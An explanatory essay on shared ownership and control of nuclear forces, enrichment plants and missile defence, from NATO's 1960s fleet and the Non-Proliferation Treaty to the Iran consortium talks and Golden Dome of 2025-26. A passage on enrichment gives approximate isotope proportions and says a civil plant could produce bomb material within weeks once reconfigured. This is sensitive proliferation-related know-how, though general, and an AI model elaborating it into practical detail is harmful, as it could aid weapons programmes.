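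On 17 December 1964 Johnson signed National Security Action Memorandum 322, the guidelines that contained the clause on a future united Europe. American officials were not to press for a binding agreement or appear to be in a hurry. Washington would make no deal with Britain that ignored German interests, or with West Germany that ignored those of other Europeans, and it would keep any agreement open to France. These conditions gave several governments the means to delay an agreement. Johnson then leaked the memorandum to The New York Times so that the fleet's supporters in the State Department could not ignore it.

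He still saw possible gains in a joint force, listing first Britain's exit from strategic deterrence and second a lower risk of a "separate nuclear adventure" by the Germans. But he would no longer use American influence to get them. When he and Erhard met in December 1965, their joint statement did not mention the fleet, and The New York Times declared the plan dead. That was slightly premature, because Erhard had brought a new proposal for shared weapons to the meeting, and the talks continued into 1966.

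### From shared ships to shared planning

McNamara had meanwhile suggested that the allies share information and planning instead of ships. In mid-1965 he proposed a small committee of defence ministers to discuss how NATO might use nuclear weapons, and it first met that November. According to the State Department's history of these years, NATO handed this work to two permanent bodies in December 1966, including the Nuclear Planning Group. West Germany gained a seat in that group but did not own any of the weapons.

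Giving up the fleet also made it easier to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The negotiators had disagreed about what counted as spreading nuclear weapons. The American draft of August 1965 would have forbidden any increase in the number of states and organisations with an independent power to use them. It would have allowed a fleet under an American veto, since the fleet would have had no independent power to use its weapons. It might even have allowed a European force without the veto, if Britain or France had given up its own arsenal to create it. The Soviet draft would have banned giving non-nuclear states any share in ownership or control, with or without a veto.

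The final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to the Soviet position. In Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive the weapons or control over them. A jointly owned fleet would be such a recipient, so the United States could not lawfully give it warheads today, even if the United States kept a veto over every launch.

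The American government interpreted the treaty as allowing two arrangements, and it gave this interpretation to its allies and showed it to Soviet negotiators. A new federal European state could inherit the arsenal of one of its members, provided that the new state controlled its own defence and foreign policy. Rusk made this argument against Healey. The United States could also station its weapons in allied countries, because it would not transfer them unless there was a decision to go to war, and the treaty would then no longer apply.

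### NATO nuclear sharing today

NATO's current arrangements depend on that second point. By outside estimates, roughly 100 American nuclear bombs are in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States owns the bombs, and its soldiers guard them. Most of the host countries also provide aircraft and pilots to drop them. A mission would need political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join these arrangements while keeping its own missile submarines.

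Many states without nuclear weapons object that the pilots train in peacetime for a transfer that the treaty forbids. The American answer is consistent with the text, but it means the treaty would lapse when a transfer would matter most. Russia criticised NATO's practice for years, then in 2023 began stationing its own nuclear weapons in Belarus, saying it would keep control of them.

Because the bombs are on land, the host countries could try to seize them, a risk the fleet's designers wanted to avoid. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the outside power supply to Incirlik, the air base where the American bombs are kept, and arrested its Turkish commander for supporting the plot. There is no sign that anyone tried to take the bombs. To use them, a host would have to overcome the American guards and then the coded locks, which are meant to stop anyone without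 authorisation from setting off a bomb. Even if the United States lost custody of the bombs, the locks would preserve its control over their use, at least until skilled technicians had had time to work on them.

### The European debate of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 revived the doubts of the 1960s. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, called for talks with Britain and France on whether their nuclear weapons could also protect Germany. President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on the subject in March, but said the decision to fire would always belong to the French president.

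Britain and France went further on 10 July 2025, when Macron and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, stated in the Northwood Declaration that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. They said that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries. They also set up a steering group, led by the French president's office and the British Cabinet Office, to coordinate policy, capabilities and operations. The declaration did not create a joint force, and each leader can still fire without the other's consent or refuse the other's request to fire.

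In March 2026, Macron offered other allies a larger role under a policy he called forward deterrence. Countries including Germany and Poland could take part in French nuclear exercises and might temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. He also announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, but again ruled out sharing the decision to use it.

Under these proposals, national governments keep ownership, custody and release authority, which avoids the problem of a fleet that needs several governments' consent. The proposals also comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would forbid France to transfer warheads to a jointly owned European force. Germany is also bound by the 1990 treaty on its reunification, in which it again renounced possessing or controlling nuclear weapons. A federal European state could lawfully inherit the French arsenal, but such a state is no closer in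 practice than it was when Rusk and Healey argued about it.

Germany and Poland would therefore gain a second protector but no power to order a launch. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York for Hamburg, and a Polish government can ask whether a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw. France's promise is more believable than America's in one respect, because France is closer to the danger and more bound up with its neighbours' fate. But France has only about 290 warheads, against several thousand American ones, and its 2027 presidential election could bring in a leader with a narrower view of French interests.

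## Jointly owned nuclear fuel and enrichment plants

Several governments set up joint ownership of nuclear fuel and the plants that make it, although none ever created a jointly owned missile fleet. Most of the partners wanted to share the high cost of the technology and secure fuel for their power stations, but the same plants could also have made material for bombs.

About one in every 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. A plant that removes 120 of the other atoms raises the share of uranium-235 to 5 per cent, which suits most power reactors. Removing 15 more raises it to 20 per cent, and removing most of the last four raises it to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste, but these proportions are about right. Uranium fit for a power station has therefore already had most of the enrichment necessary for a bomb. A plant that supplies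 one large reactor does roughly 25 times as much enrichment in a year as one bomb requires, so its operators could make the material for a bomb in about two weeks once they had rearranged the machinery.

### Eisenhower's bank of fissile material

*Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), President Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, proposed a much smaller form of international ownership than the 1946 plan. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would store and guard it, then allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Eisenhower said that scientists could make the stockpile "essentially immune to surprise seizure", but did not explain how.

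He thought the plan's great merit was that it could begin without worldwide inspection, which had divided the negotiators for years. This was possible because the plan left every mine, plant and bomb under national control, but it also meant that a government that produced more fissile material each year than it gave away would still be arming.

Eisenhower also saw an advantage for the United States. He wrote in his diary two days later that it could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Suppose the Americans had enough material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviets enough for 100. If the Americans gave up enough for 100 and the Soviets enough for 50, the American lead would grow from ten to one to eighteen to one. Moscow raised another objection with Washington in 1954, that spreading power reactors around the world could increase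 the supply of plutonium for bombs.

### What the IAEA Statute kept

Governments completed the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency began work the next year. Under the Statute, members may contribute whatever quantities of fissile material they "deem advisable" and may store it themselves. The agency can then tell a contributor to deliver the material to another member. Contributors cannot choose which project receives their material.

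Some ideas from 1946 survived in the IAEA's rules for its own depots. Its Statute requires the agency to protect its stocks against forcible seizure and to spread them so that no country or region holds a large amount, and it includes guards among the agency's staff. But these rules applied to little material. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but most countries that wanted fuel preferred to buy it directly from a supplier, and the IAEA became mainly an inspectorate.

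The Statute also gave the agency a power that could have mattered more. Article XII allows the IAEA to require governments to deposit with it any plutonium they obtain by reprocessing used reactor fuel, and might otherwise stockpile, beyond what they need for research or for reactors already built or under construction. This power applies only to the agency's own projects and where governments have asked for its safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency must also return the plutonium promptly when the owner requests it for peaceful use.

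The IAEA has never used its power to store surplus plutonium. Experts from its member states discussed an international plutonium store between 1978 and 1982, but could not agree on the terms of release. Some thought a government should only have to declare that it needed the plutonium, while others wanted the agency to check the need first. Under the looser rule, a government could have recovered its plutonium within months by announcing a new reactor. The stricter rule would have let the agency refuse, but governments with large reprocessing programmes did not want to submit their energy plans to it.

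### Euratom

In March 1957, six West European states signed the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Article 86 makes special fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives whoever has lawfully acquired the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and the treaty's other obligations. A utility that buys enriched uranium therefore holds it, decides when to use it and bears any loss, although the Community legally owns it.

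Euratom has several powers over nuclear fuel. Its Supply Agency has the right to conclude supply contracts and first claim to material produced in the member states. Its inspectors check the accounts, and the European Commission can punish a company by withdrawing its material or putting it under outside administration for up to four months. The Commission imposed outside administration in 1990 on a fuel factory at Lingen in Germany, which had sent enriched uranium to the United States without accounting for it. None of these powers depends on ownership, since governments routinely inspect and penalise factories they do not own.

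The Community also does not own the material that matters most for war, because its title covers only material subject to Euratom's safeguards, and these exclude material that a member state has set aside for defence. France, a founding member, tested its first bomb less than three years after signing the treaty.

Britain's departure from Euratom showed that Euratom's legal ownership of fissile material had little practical effect. When the transition period ended in December 2020, ownership of most of the fissile material in Britain passed to the organisations that already had the right to use it. Britain did not have to move any of its civil plutonium, one of the largest stocks in the world.

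### Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing the gas centrifuge in the 1960s. A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Thousands of them linked together enrich uranium with far less electricity than a diffusion plant uses. The three governments combined their work under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, and the company Urenco followed in 1971. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it today, and two German utilities share the rest.

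A Joint Committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on matters such as safeguards and the transfer of centrifuge technology. Each government can therefore block a decision, although one that objects alone comes under pressure from its partners. In the late 1970s Dutch politicians held up a contract to enrich uranium for Brazil, demanding stricter control of the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead, and the Dutch eventually accepted softer terms.

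Urenco has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and, since 1985, Gronau in Germany. This spread resembles the strategic balance that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946, but it came about mostly because each government wanted the jobs and technology at home.

The partners lost their designs through espionage. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate West German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and suppliers' names, then set up the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

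Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, derives from a design he took from the Netherlands.

Joint ownership made Khan's theft of centrifuge designs more damaging, because the partnership had brought West German designs to a Dutch site. The partners could veto transfers that a government proposed, but the veto did not cover theft by an individual. Because Khan took designs rather than equipment, he did not need to seize a plant, and Urenco lost none of its machines.

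### Eurodif and Iran's 10 per cent

In 1973 France founded the company Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to build a diffusion plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. The partners were to receive shares of the output in proportion to what they paid, but the plant was in France, and France did not share the enrichment technology with them.

Sweden soon withdrew from Eurodif, and Iran took over its 10 per cent share in 1975. Iran held the share through its 40 per cent stake in Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards construction.

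The plant started production in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government, which at first had little interest in nuclear power, cancelled its fuel contract, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. When it later revived the nuclear programme and wanted its share of the uranium, France refused, and eventually argued that the contract had expired in 1990. A settlement in 1991 dealt with the loan. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

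Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel. They tend to leave out that Iran broke the contract first. But France kept refusing to deliver after Iran had changed its mind, and Iran's shareholding gave it no way to force delivery. France could stop deliveries because it had custody of both the plant and the enriched uranium.

### The IAEA fuel bank

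A shared reserve might reassure a country in Iran's position without giving it a share in a plant. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to create one if governments gave another $100 million. The United States contributed nearly $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each. Norway and Kazakhstan gave most of the rest. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in Kazakhstan in late 2019.

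The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about one full load for a typical large power reactor. The IAEA has title, while a Kazakh metallurgical plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk stores the material. The agency's director general can release it if a country meets three conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it cannot buy fuel on the market or from another government.
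2. The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and no question about its safeguards is before the board.
3. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

The country also pays the market price in advance and must find a company to turn the uranium into fuel rods. The board doesn't need to vote on each request because it settled the criteria beforehand.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank. A reserve can be useful even if no one draws on it, but this one excludes many of the governments most likely to need it. When suppliers cut off a country for political reasons, it is usually because they suspect it of seeking a bomb. Such a country is likely to have a safeguards case before the IAEA's board, which would make it ineligible. Iran had one for most of the period after 2003.

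Kazakhstan could seize the uranium, but it has no enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material. The choice of host therefore does more to keep the uranium out of weapons than the agency's legal ownership does.

### Did joint ownership reduce national enrichment?

| Arrangement | Title | Custody | Who could refuse supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | The Community | Utilities and other lawful holders | The Community, mainly as a penalty |
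| Urenco | Two governments and two German utilities | Urenco's staff in each host country | Each of the three governments, over sensitive exports |
| Eurodif | Shareholders from five countries | French operators | France |
| IAEA fuel bank | The IAEA | A Kazakh company | The IAEA, under fixed criteria |

Eurodif is the best evidence that shared plants can replace national ones. Belgium, Italy and Spain bought into it and never built industrial enrichment plants of their own. But Sweden left the partnership and did not build one either, so the other three might not have built plants even without Eurodif. They had good reason to buy enriched uranium on the ordinary market instead. Four large suppliers, in Russia, western Europe and China, can now enrich enough uranium for the world's power reactors, at a lower cost than a small national plant.

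All three Urenco partners ended up with an enrichment plant, so the venture did not reduce the number of countries that had one. But it let partners observe West German and Dutch enrichment, and they would have noticed an attempt to make bomb material. This had some value for governments that still worried about a German bomb.

The fuel bank has achieved even less. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment, but it did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the IAEA's board had approved the bank, and it buys its fuel under commercial contracts.

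These schemes mainly shared costs, profits and fuel among countries that were already willing to cooperate. The exception was Iran, which became a shareholder in another country's plant and later built its own.

### The proposed consortium with Iran, 2025

By spring 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and the United States wanted it to stop enriching altogether. Both governments were interested in a regional consortium that would make reactor fuel. Accounts differ on who suggested it. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented a plan on 11 May that included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An American official quoted in Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credited the idea to Oman, the mediator.

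The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, made Iran a written offer on 31 May. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that it would have allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium for a time, to no more than 3 per cent, in plants above ground. Iran would have had to put its underground plants out of operation, build no new ones and stop developing centrifuges. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) listed the consortium's possible members as the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and perhaps Turkey.

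The US offer to Iran was unclear about where the joint plant would be. American officials said it could not be in Iran, while a senior Iranian told Axios that a consortium based anywhere else was "certainly doomed to fail". Iran would also have had to end its own enrichment once it began to receive the promised benefits, such as help building reactors (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025, *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*).

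The shareholding could have been identical in either place, but the risks would have fallen on different parties:

- **In Iran**, the government could have expelled the foreign staff and kept a working plant, with Iranian engineers who knew how to run it. The other members would have had title and a grievance.
- **Outside Iran**, the host could have withheld the fuel, as France did. Iran would by then have closed its own plants, so it would have been more dependent than it was in 1979.

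Omani and Saudi officials discussed an island in the Persian Gulf as a compromise site for enrichment. Iranian negotiators planned to propose an Iranian island, such as Kish or Qeshm. Iran could then have said that enrichment continued on its soil, and the United States could have said that none took place on the mainland. An island plant would still have been in Iranian custody, but it would have been much easier to watch and to bomb than the existing plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Other governments could therefore have responded faster if Iran seized it.

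Under another proposal, described by Responsible Statecraft, Iran would have manufactured the centrifuges, but the enrichment would have taken place in a neutral country or on an Iranian island. This would have preserved Iranian jobs and prestige, but also the skill Iran would most need to build a secret plant.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American offer on 4 June. He said in a speech that stopping enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025). Israel attacked Iran nine days later, and on 22 June the United States bombed the main enrichment plants.

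### After the wars of 2025 and 2026

The bombing left Iran with much less to contribute to a joint company. Iran's main plants no longer worked, and about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably lay under the rubble. UN sanctions returned that September. Iran nevertheless proposed a consortium again in early February 2026, this time to make fuel rods for civilian use. Israel Hayom's *Iranian FM* (2026) reports that Iran still insisted on having the plant on its territory and that the United States still rejected this.

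American officials demanded "zero enrichment" but were willing to study a token programme if Iran could prove that it posed no threat, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026). On 26 February Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume at up to 20 per cent to supply research reactors. It would not accumulate enriched uranium as gas, the form needed for further enrichment.

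Witkoff offered free American fuel instead. Iran refused, calling the offer an assault on its dignity, and Witkoff took the refusal as proof that Iran wanted enrichment for its own sake. Davenport (2026) argues in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* that the refusal was predictable. President Donald Trump had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement while Iran was complying with it, and Congress could have blocked the fuel deliveries. Iran's experience with Eurodif also made the refusal predictable. None of this shows that Iran's intentions were peaceful, since a government that wanted the option of a bomb would also have refused.

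The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. After a ceasefire in April, the negotiators argued mostly about how long Iran would stop enriching. The United States wanted 20 years and Iran offered five, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Says Ball in Iran’s Court as Push Grows to End War*. In June the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). It left enrichment to a final agreement, to be negotiated within 60 days unless both sides extended the talks. It also provided, at a minimum, for diluting Iran's existing stock of enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision.

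That period ended in August without a final agreement. In November mediators from Qatar and Pakistan were reportedly proposing to limit enrichment in Iran to 3.67 per cent, the ceiling in the 2015 agreement (Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing Al Arabiya). Arab News' *Trump says he wants ‘real deal’ with Iran* (2026) reported on 20 November that Araghchi still refused to let enriched uranium leave the country. Since the spring, the reported bargaining has been over limits on Iran's national programme and what happens to its uranium. Joint ownership has not been prominent, although a final agreement could still include a consortium.

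### An American plant on Saudi soil

The United States has become more willing to consider enrichment in Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement under which they would begin a two-year joint study of enrichment once the agreement took effect. If the study supports a plant in Saudi Arabia, the plant could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after a further study. The Arms Control Association (2026) says the United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

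The enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia might be a "black box" that Saudi staff could not enter. Nuclear Engineering International expects an American consortium to own, guard and manage the centrifuges. The United States would then have title and everyday custody, but the plant would be on Saudi territory. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could seize or nationalise it if relations broke down.

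Centrifuges of Urenco's design already run in France and the United States under agreements that keep the technology secret from the host country. Both countries had nuclear weapons decades before the centrifuges arrived, so neither would gain much by seizing them. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, and its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would build one too "as soon as possible". If his government seized an American-run centrifuge plant in Saudi Arabia, it would gain working machines and a design to copy, unless the operators disabled the centrifuges before they left.

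## Offers to share missile defence, 1983 to 2026

A missile defence only destroys incoming weapons, unlike an enrichment plant, which can produce material for bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless restricted such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. Since 1983, American and Russian leaders have offered several times to share a larger defence, partly to show that it would not threaten anyone.

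### Why a shield can threaten

A country with nuclear weapons deters attack mainly by being able to strike back. An opponent's missile defence weakens that threat, most of all when the opponent attacks first.

Suppose A fires 1,000 warheads at B's 1,000 missiles, each of which carries one warhead, and every shot has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. B has about 100 missiles left. A has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, so about 20 of B's warheads get through. If B had fired all its missiles first, the same interceptors would have stopped about 80 warheads and let about 920 through. The interceptors cut the number of warheads that hit A by about 80 per cent if A strikes first, but by only about 8 per cent if B does.

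Twenty warheads could still kill millions of people, which might be enough to deter A, but B's leaders could not count on that. They might build more missiles, or prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

Giving B an identical shield helps only if B uses it to guard its missiles:

| Who has a shield | B's surviving missiles | Warheads that reach A |
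|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 100 | 20 |
| Both; B guards its cities | 100 | 20 |
| Both; B guards its missiles | 172 | 92 |

In the last case, B stops 80 of A's warheads, and the other 920 destroy 828 of B's missiles. A's interceptors then stop 80 of the 172 missiles that B fires back. Sharing could restore nearly all of B's power to retaliate if B's copy works. But A designed the shield and would know its weak points. B could also study its copy to learn how to get past A's, which gives A's generals a reason to oppose sharing it.

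Governments have discussed sharing at four levels:

- **Warning data**, meaning what satellites and radars detect when someone launches a missile.
- **Technology**, meaning research and designs that a partner can use to build its own defences.
- **Interceptors**, which one country can supply to another or several can own together.
- **The decision to fire**, or release. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, so partners would have to settle the firing rules in advance.

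### Reagan's offer to Gorbachev

President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative on 23 March 1983, asking scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He conceded in the speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy (excerpts in *The Star Wars Speech*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004).

Six days later a reporter suggested the plan would set off a new arms race. Reagan replied that a future president could offer the Soviets the same defensive weapon, to prove that nobody needed to keep nuclear missiles. Another reporter asked about sharing research data immediately, and Reagan said he had not given that any thought, according to the American Presidency Project's *Question-and-Answer Session With Reporters on Domestic and Foreign Policy Issues* (1983).

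At the Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that he meant to make the missile defence research available. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sees Hope on Arms Control* reported that he thought this should answer Soviet fears, but Gorbachev still insisted that the United States abandon the project.

Reagan and Gorbachev met again at Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. According to the American record of that afternoon, Reagan offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He acknowledged Gorbachev's fear of a first strike from behind a shield, but said that eliminating the missiles would remove it.

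That answer was sound for the end of the process, but the years of reductions would have been more dangerous. If A and B in the example each cut their missiles to 500, a first strike by A would leave B with about 50. A could then fire two interceptors at each incoming warhead, and only about two would get through. Gorbachev therefore wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years while they disarmed, and to keep work on new defences in the laboratory.

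Gorbachev also told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share seriously, because the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He thought handing over America's most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", which he did not expect. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev replied that he doubted Reagan knew what the project contained.

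Gorbachev had good reason not to believe the offer, whatever he thought of Reagan's sincerity. The United States and its allies restricted sales of much less sensitive equipment to the Soviet bloc. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before engineers could finish a shield. A later president or Congress could refuse to hand it over after the Soviet Union had relied on the promise and destroyed missiles.

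Reagan also recalled that after the war the United States had offered to turn its nuclear weapons over to international control. He did not mention that under the Baruch Plan the United States would have kept them until the controls were working. Both the 1946 plan and the 1986 offer required Moscow to act on an American promise that would not have to be fulfilled until years later.

The last session, on 12 October, broke down over testing. Both sides' texts would have kept the two countries in the ABM Treaty for ten years, according to the State Department's *Cold War* (1986). The American text allowed any testing the treaty permitted, but the two governments interpreted the treaty differently. The Soviet text restricted tests of space-based parts to laboratories. Reagan repeated that the Soviets could have the defence if they wanted it, but this did not settle the argument. Politburo notes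 described by the National Security Archive show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula on research by 30 October, too late for a deal.

Reagan offered to share missile defence technology and perhaps interceptors. Each country would have had its own shield, and he did not propose to give the Soviet Union any say over when American interceptors fired.

### Yeltsin's global protection system

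After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, went further than Reagan had. On 29 January 1992 he announced that Russia was ready to take part in the joint deployment of a global defence against ballistic missiles. Lepingwell, in *A Russian Reversal on SDI*, called this a radical departure from Soviet policy. Two days later Yeltsin suggested that Russia, the United States and the other nuclear powers develop and operate the system together. The Los Angeles Times, in *Yeltsin Calls for Worldwide Antimissile Defense System*, described the proposal as "more an idea than a concrete plan".

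Members who operate a shield jointly would have to decide jointly when to fire, and Yeltsin seems not to have explained how that would work. A shield run by all the nuclear powers would have to stop missiles launched by its own members. If each member had a veto, an attacker could block the launch of interceptors against its own missiles. If each could fire alone, any of them could shoot down another's test missile, or use up the interceptors before launching an attack.

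President George H. W. Bush agreed to something smaller on 17 June. In the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992), the two presidents agreed to work with allies and other interested states on "a concept" for defence against limited attacks. They created a high-level group to study an early warning centre, cooperation on technology and the necessary legal changes (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). That November, Savelyev's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (1992) described the June agreement as one to develop and deploy a "jointly controlled" system, which the presidents had not promised.

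The group met in Moscow in July and again in September, and three teams of experts began work. Savelyev considered the ABM Treaty the main obstacle, because it banned territorial defences and the groundwork for them. It also forbade the parties to transfer such systems to other states, so the allies could not easily have joined. Bill Clinton, who became president in January 1993, preferred to preserve the treaty and let the talks lapse. One joint project, a pair of experimental warning satellites called RAMOS, formally continued until the United States cancelled it in 2004.

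### The warning centre that never opened

Sharing warning data looked easier, because each country would keep control of its own interceptors. A false alarm in January 1995 also showed the need for it. Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached Yeltsin before they realised their error. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

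Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to exchange information on missile launches. The United States and Russia tried this at the turn of the millennium, when they feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and generate false warnings. Nineteen Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air force base in Colorado Springs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*.

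On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000). It provided for a permanent centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would have compared data on launches of missiles and space rockets. According to FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*, the centre would also have stored advance notices of launches. The agreement ran for ten years, and either side could end it with six months' notice.

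The centre never opened. The governments could not settle who would pay Russian taxes on American equipment or who would be liable for accidents, and neither treated these questions as urgent. The first ten-year term ran out in June 2010.

Even a working centre would have had a narrow use. Russian officers who saw an unexpected rocket could have asked the Americans at the centre what it was, but they could not have relied on the answer if the United States was really attacking. Shared warning protects against mistakes and launches by third countries, but it offers little protection against an attack by the partner.

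### NATO and Russia: one system or two

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 and later planned to place interceptors in Europe against Iranian missiles. At Lisbon in November 2010, NATO decided to protect all its European members from missiles and invited Russia to cooperate.

President Dmitry Medvedev proposed a single system divided into sectors. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia. NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, wanted two separate systems that exchanged data, because the allies had promised to defend one another and he would not hand part of that duty to a country outside the alliance.

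Medvedev's plan could have made a NATO country depend on a Russian officer to stop a missile, leaving it exposed if Russia did not fire. Rasmussen's plan would have given Russia information but no power to stop NATO from adding interceptors. NATO offered two joint centres, one to combine warning data and one to coordinate plans. Russia asked instead for a legally binding guarantee that NATO would not use its interceptors against Russian missiles. The United States would give only a political assurance, since the Senate was unlikely to accept legal limits on missile defence.

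The system NATO planned in 2010 could not have blocked a Russian retaliation, because it would have had dozens of interceptors and Russia had about 1,500 long-range warheads ready for use. Russia's concern about later improvements was better founded. In November 2020 the US Navy destroyed a mock intercontinental missile with the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor meant for the European system. By then the two sides were no longer discussing missile defence, because NATO had suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

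| Attempt | Furthest level proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's offer, 1983–1986 | Technology, perhaps interceptors | Nothing transferred |
| Global protection system, 1992 | The decision to fire | Talks on warning data and technology |
| Joint warning centre, 1998–2010 | Warning data | A signed agreement and one temporary centre |
| NATO and Russia, 2010–2014 | The decision to fire, divided by sector | Talks and a joint computer exercise |

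### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against missiles of every type, including those of Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. In September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, gave it the narrower first aim of concentrating on attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes against American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage is to link existing defences by 2028, and the second is to add newer technology by 2035.

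The narrower aim gives Russia and China little reason for reassurance. A defence built for small attacks could also stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. China has more to fear than Russia because it has several hundred warheads to Russia's several thousand.

The most disputed part is a network of interceptors in orbit. Twelve contractors had passed initial ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that such a network could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years. Guetlein told Congress in April that the military would not produce the interceptors if they were unaffordable (Fortune, 2026). Senate appropriators sharply cut a $17 billion request for Golden Dome in November (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said it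 is continuing on funds from the previous year (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

Orbiting interceptors would pass over much of the world, so in principle they could protect Moscow or Beijing as well as Washington. They could also shoot down any country's rockets, including those carrying satellites. Like the missile ships that NATO considered in the 1960s, they would have no host country that could seize them. Whoever could send them commands would have both custody of them and the power to fire them, and the United States intends to keep that control to itself.

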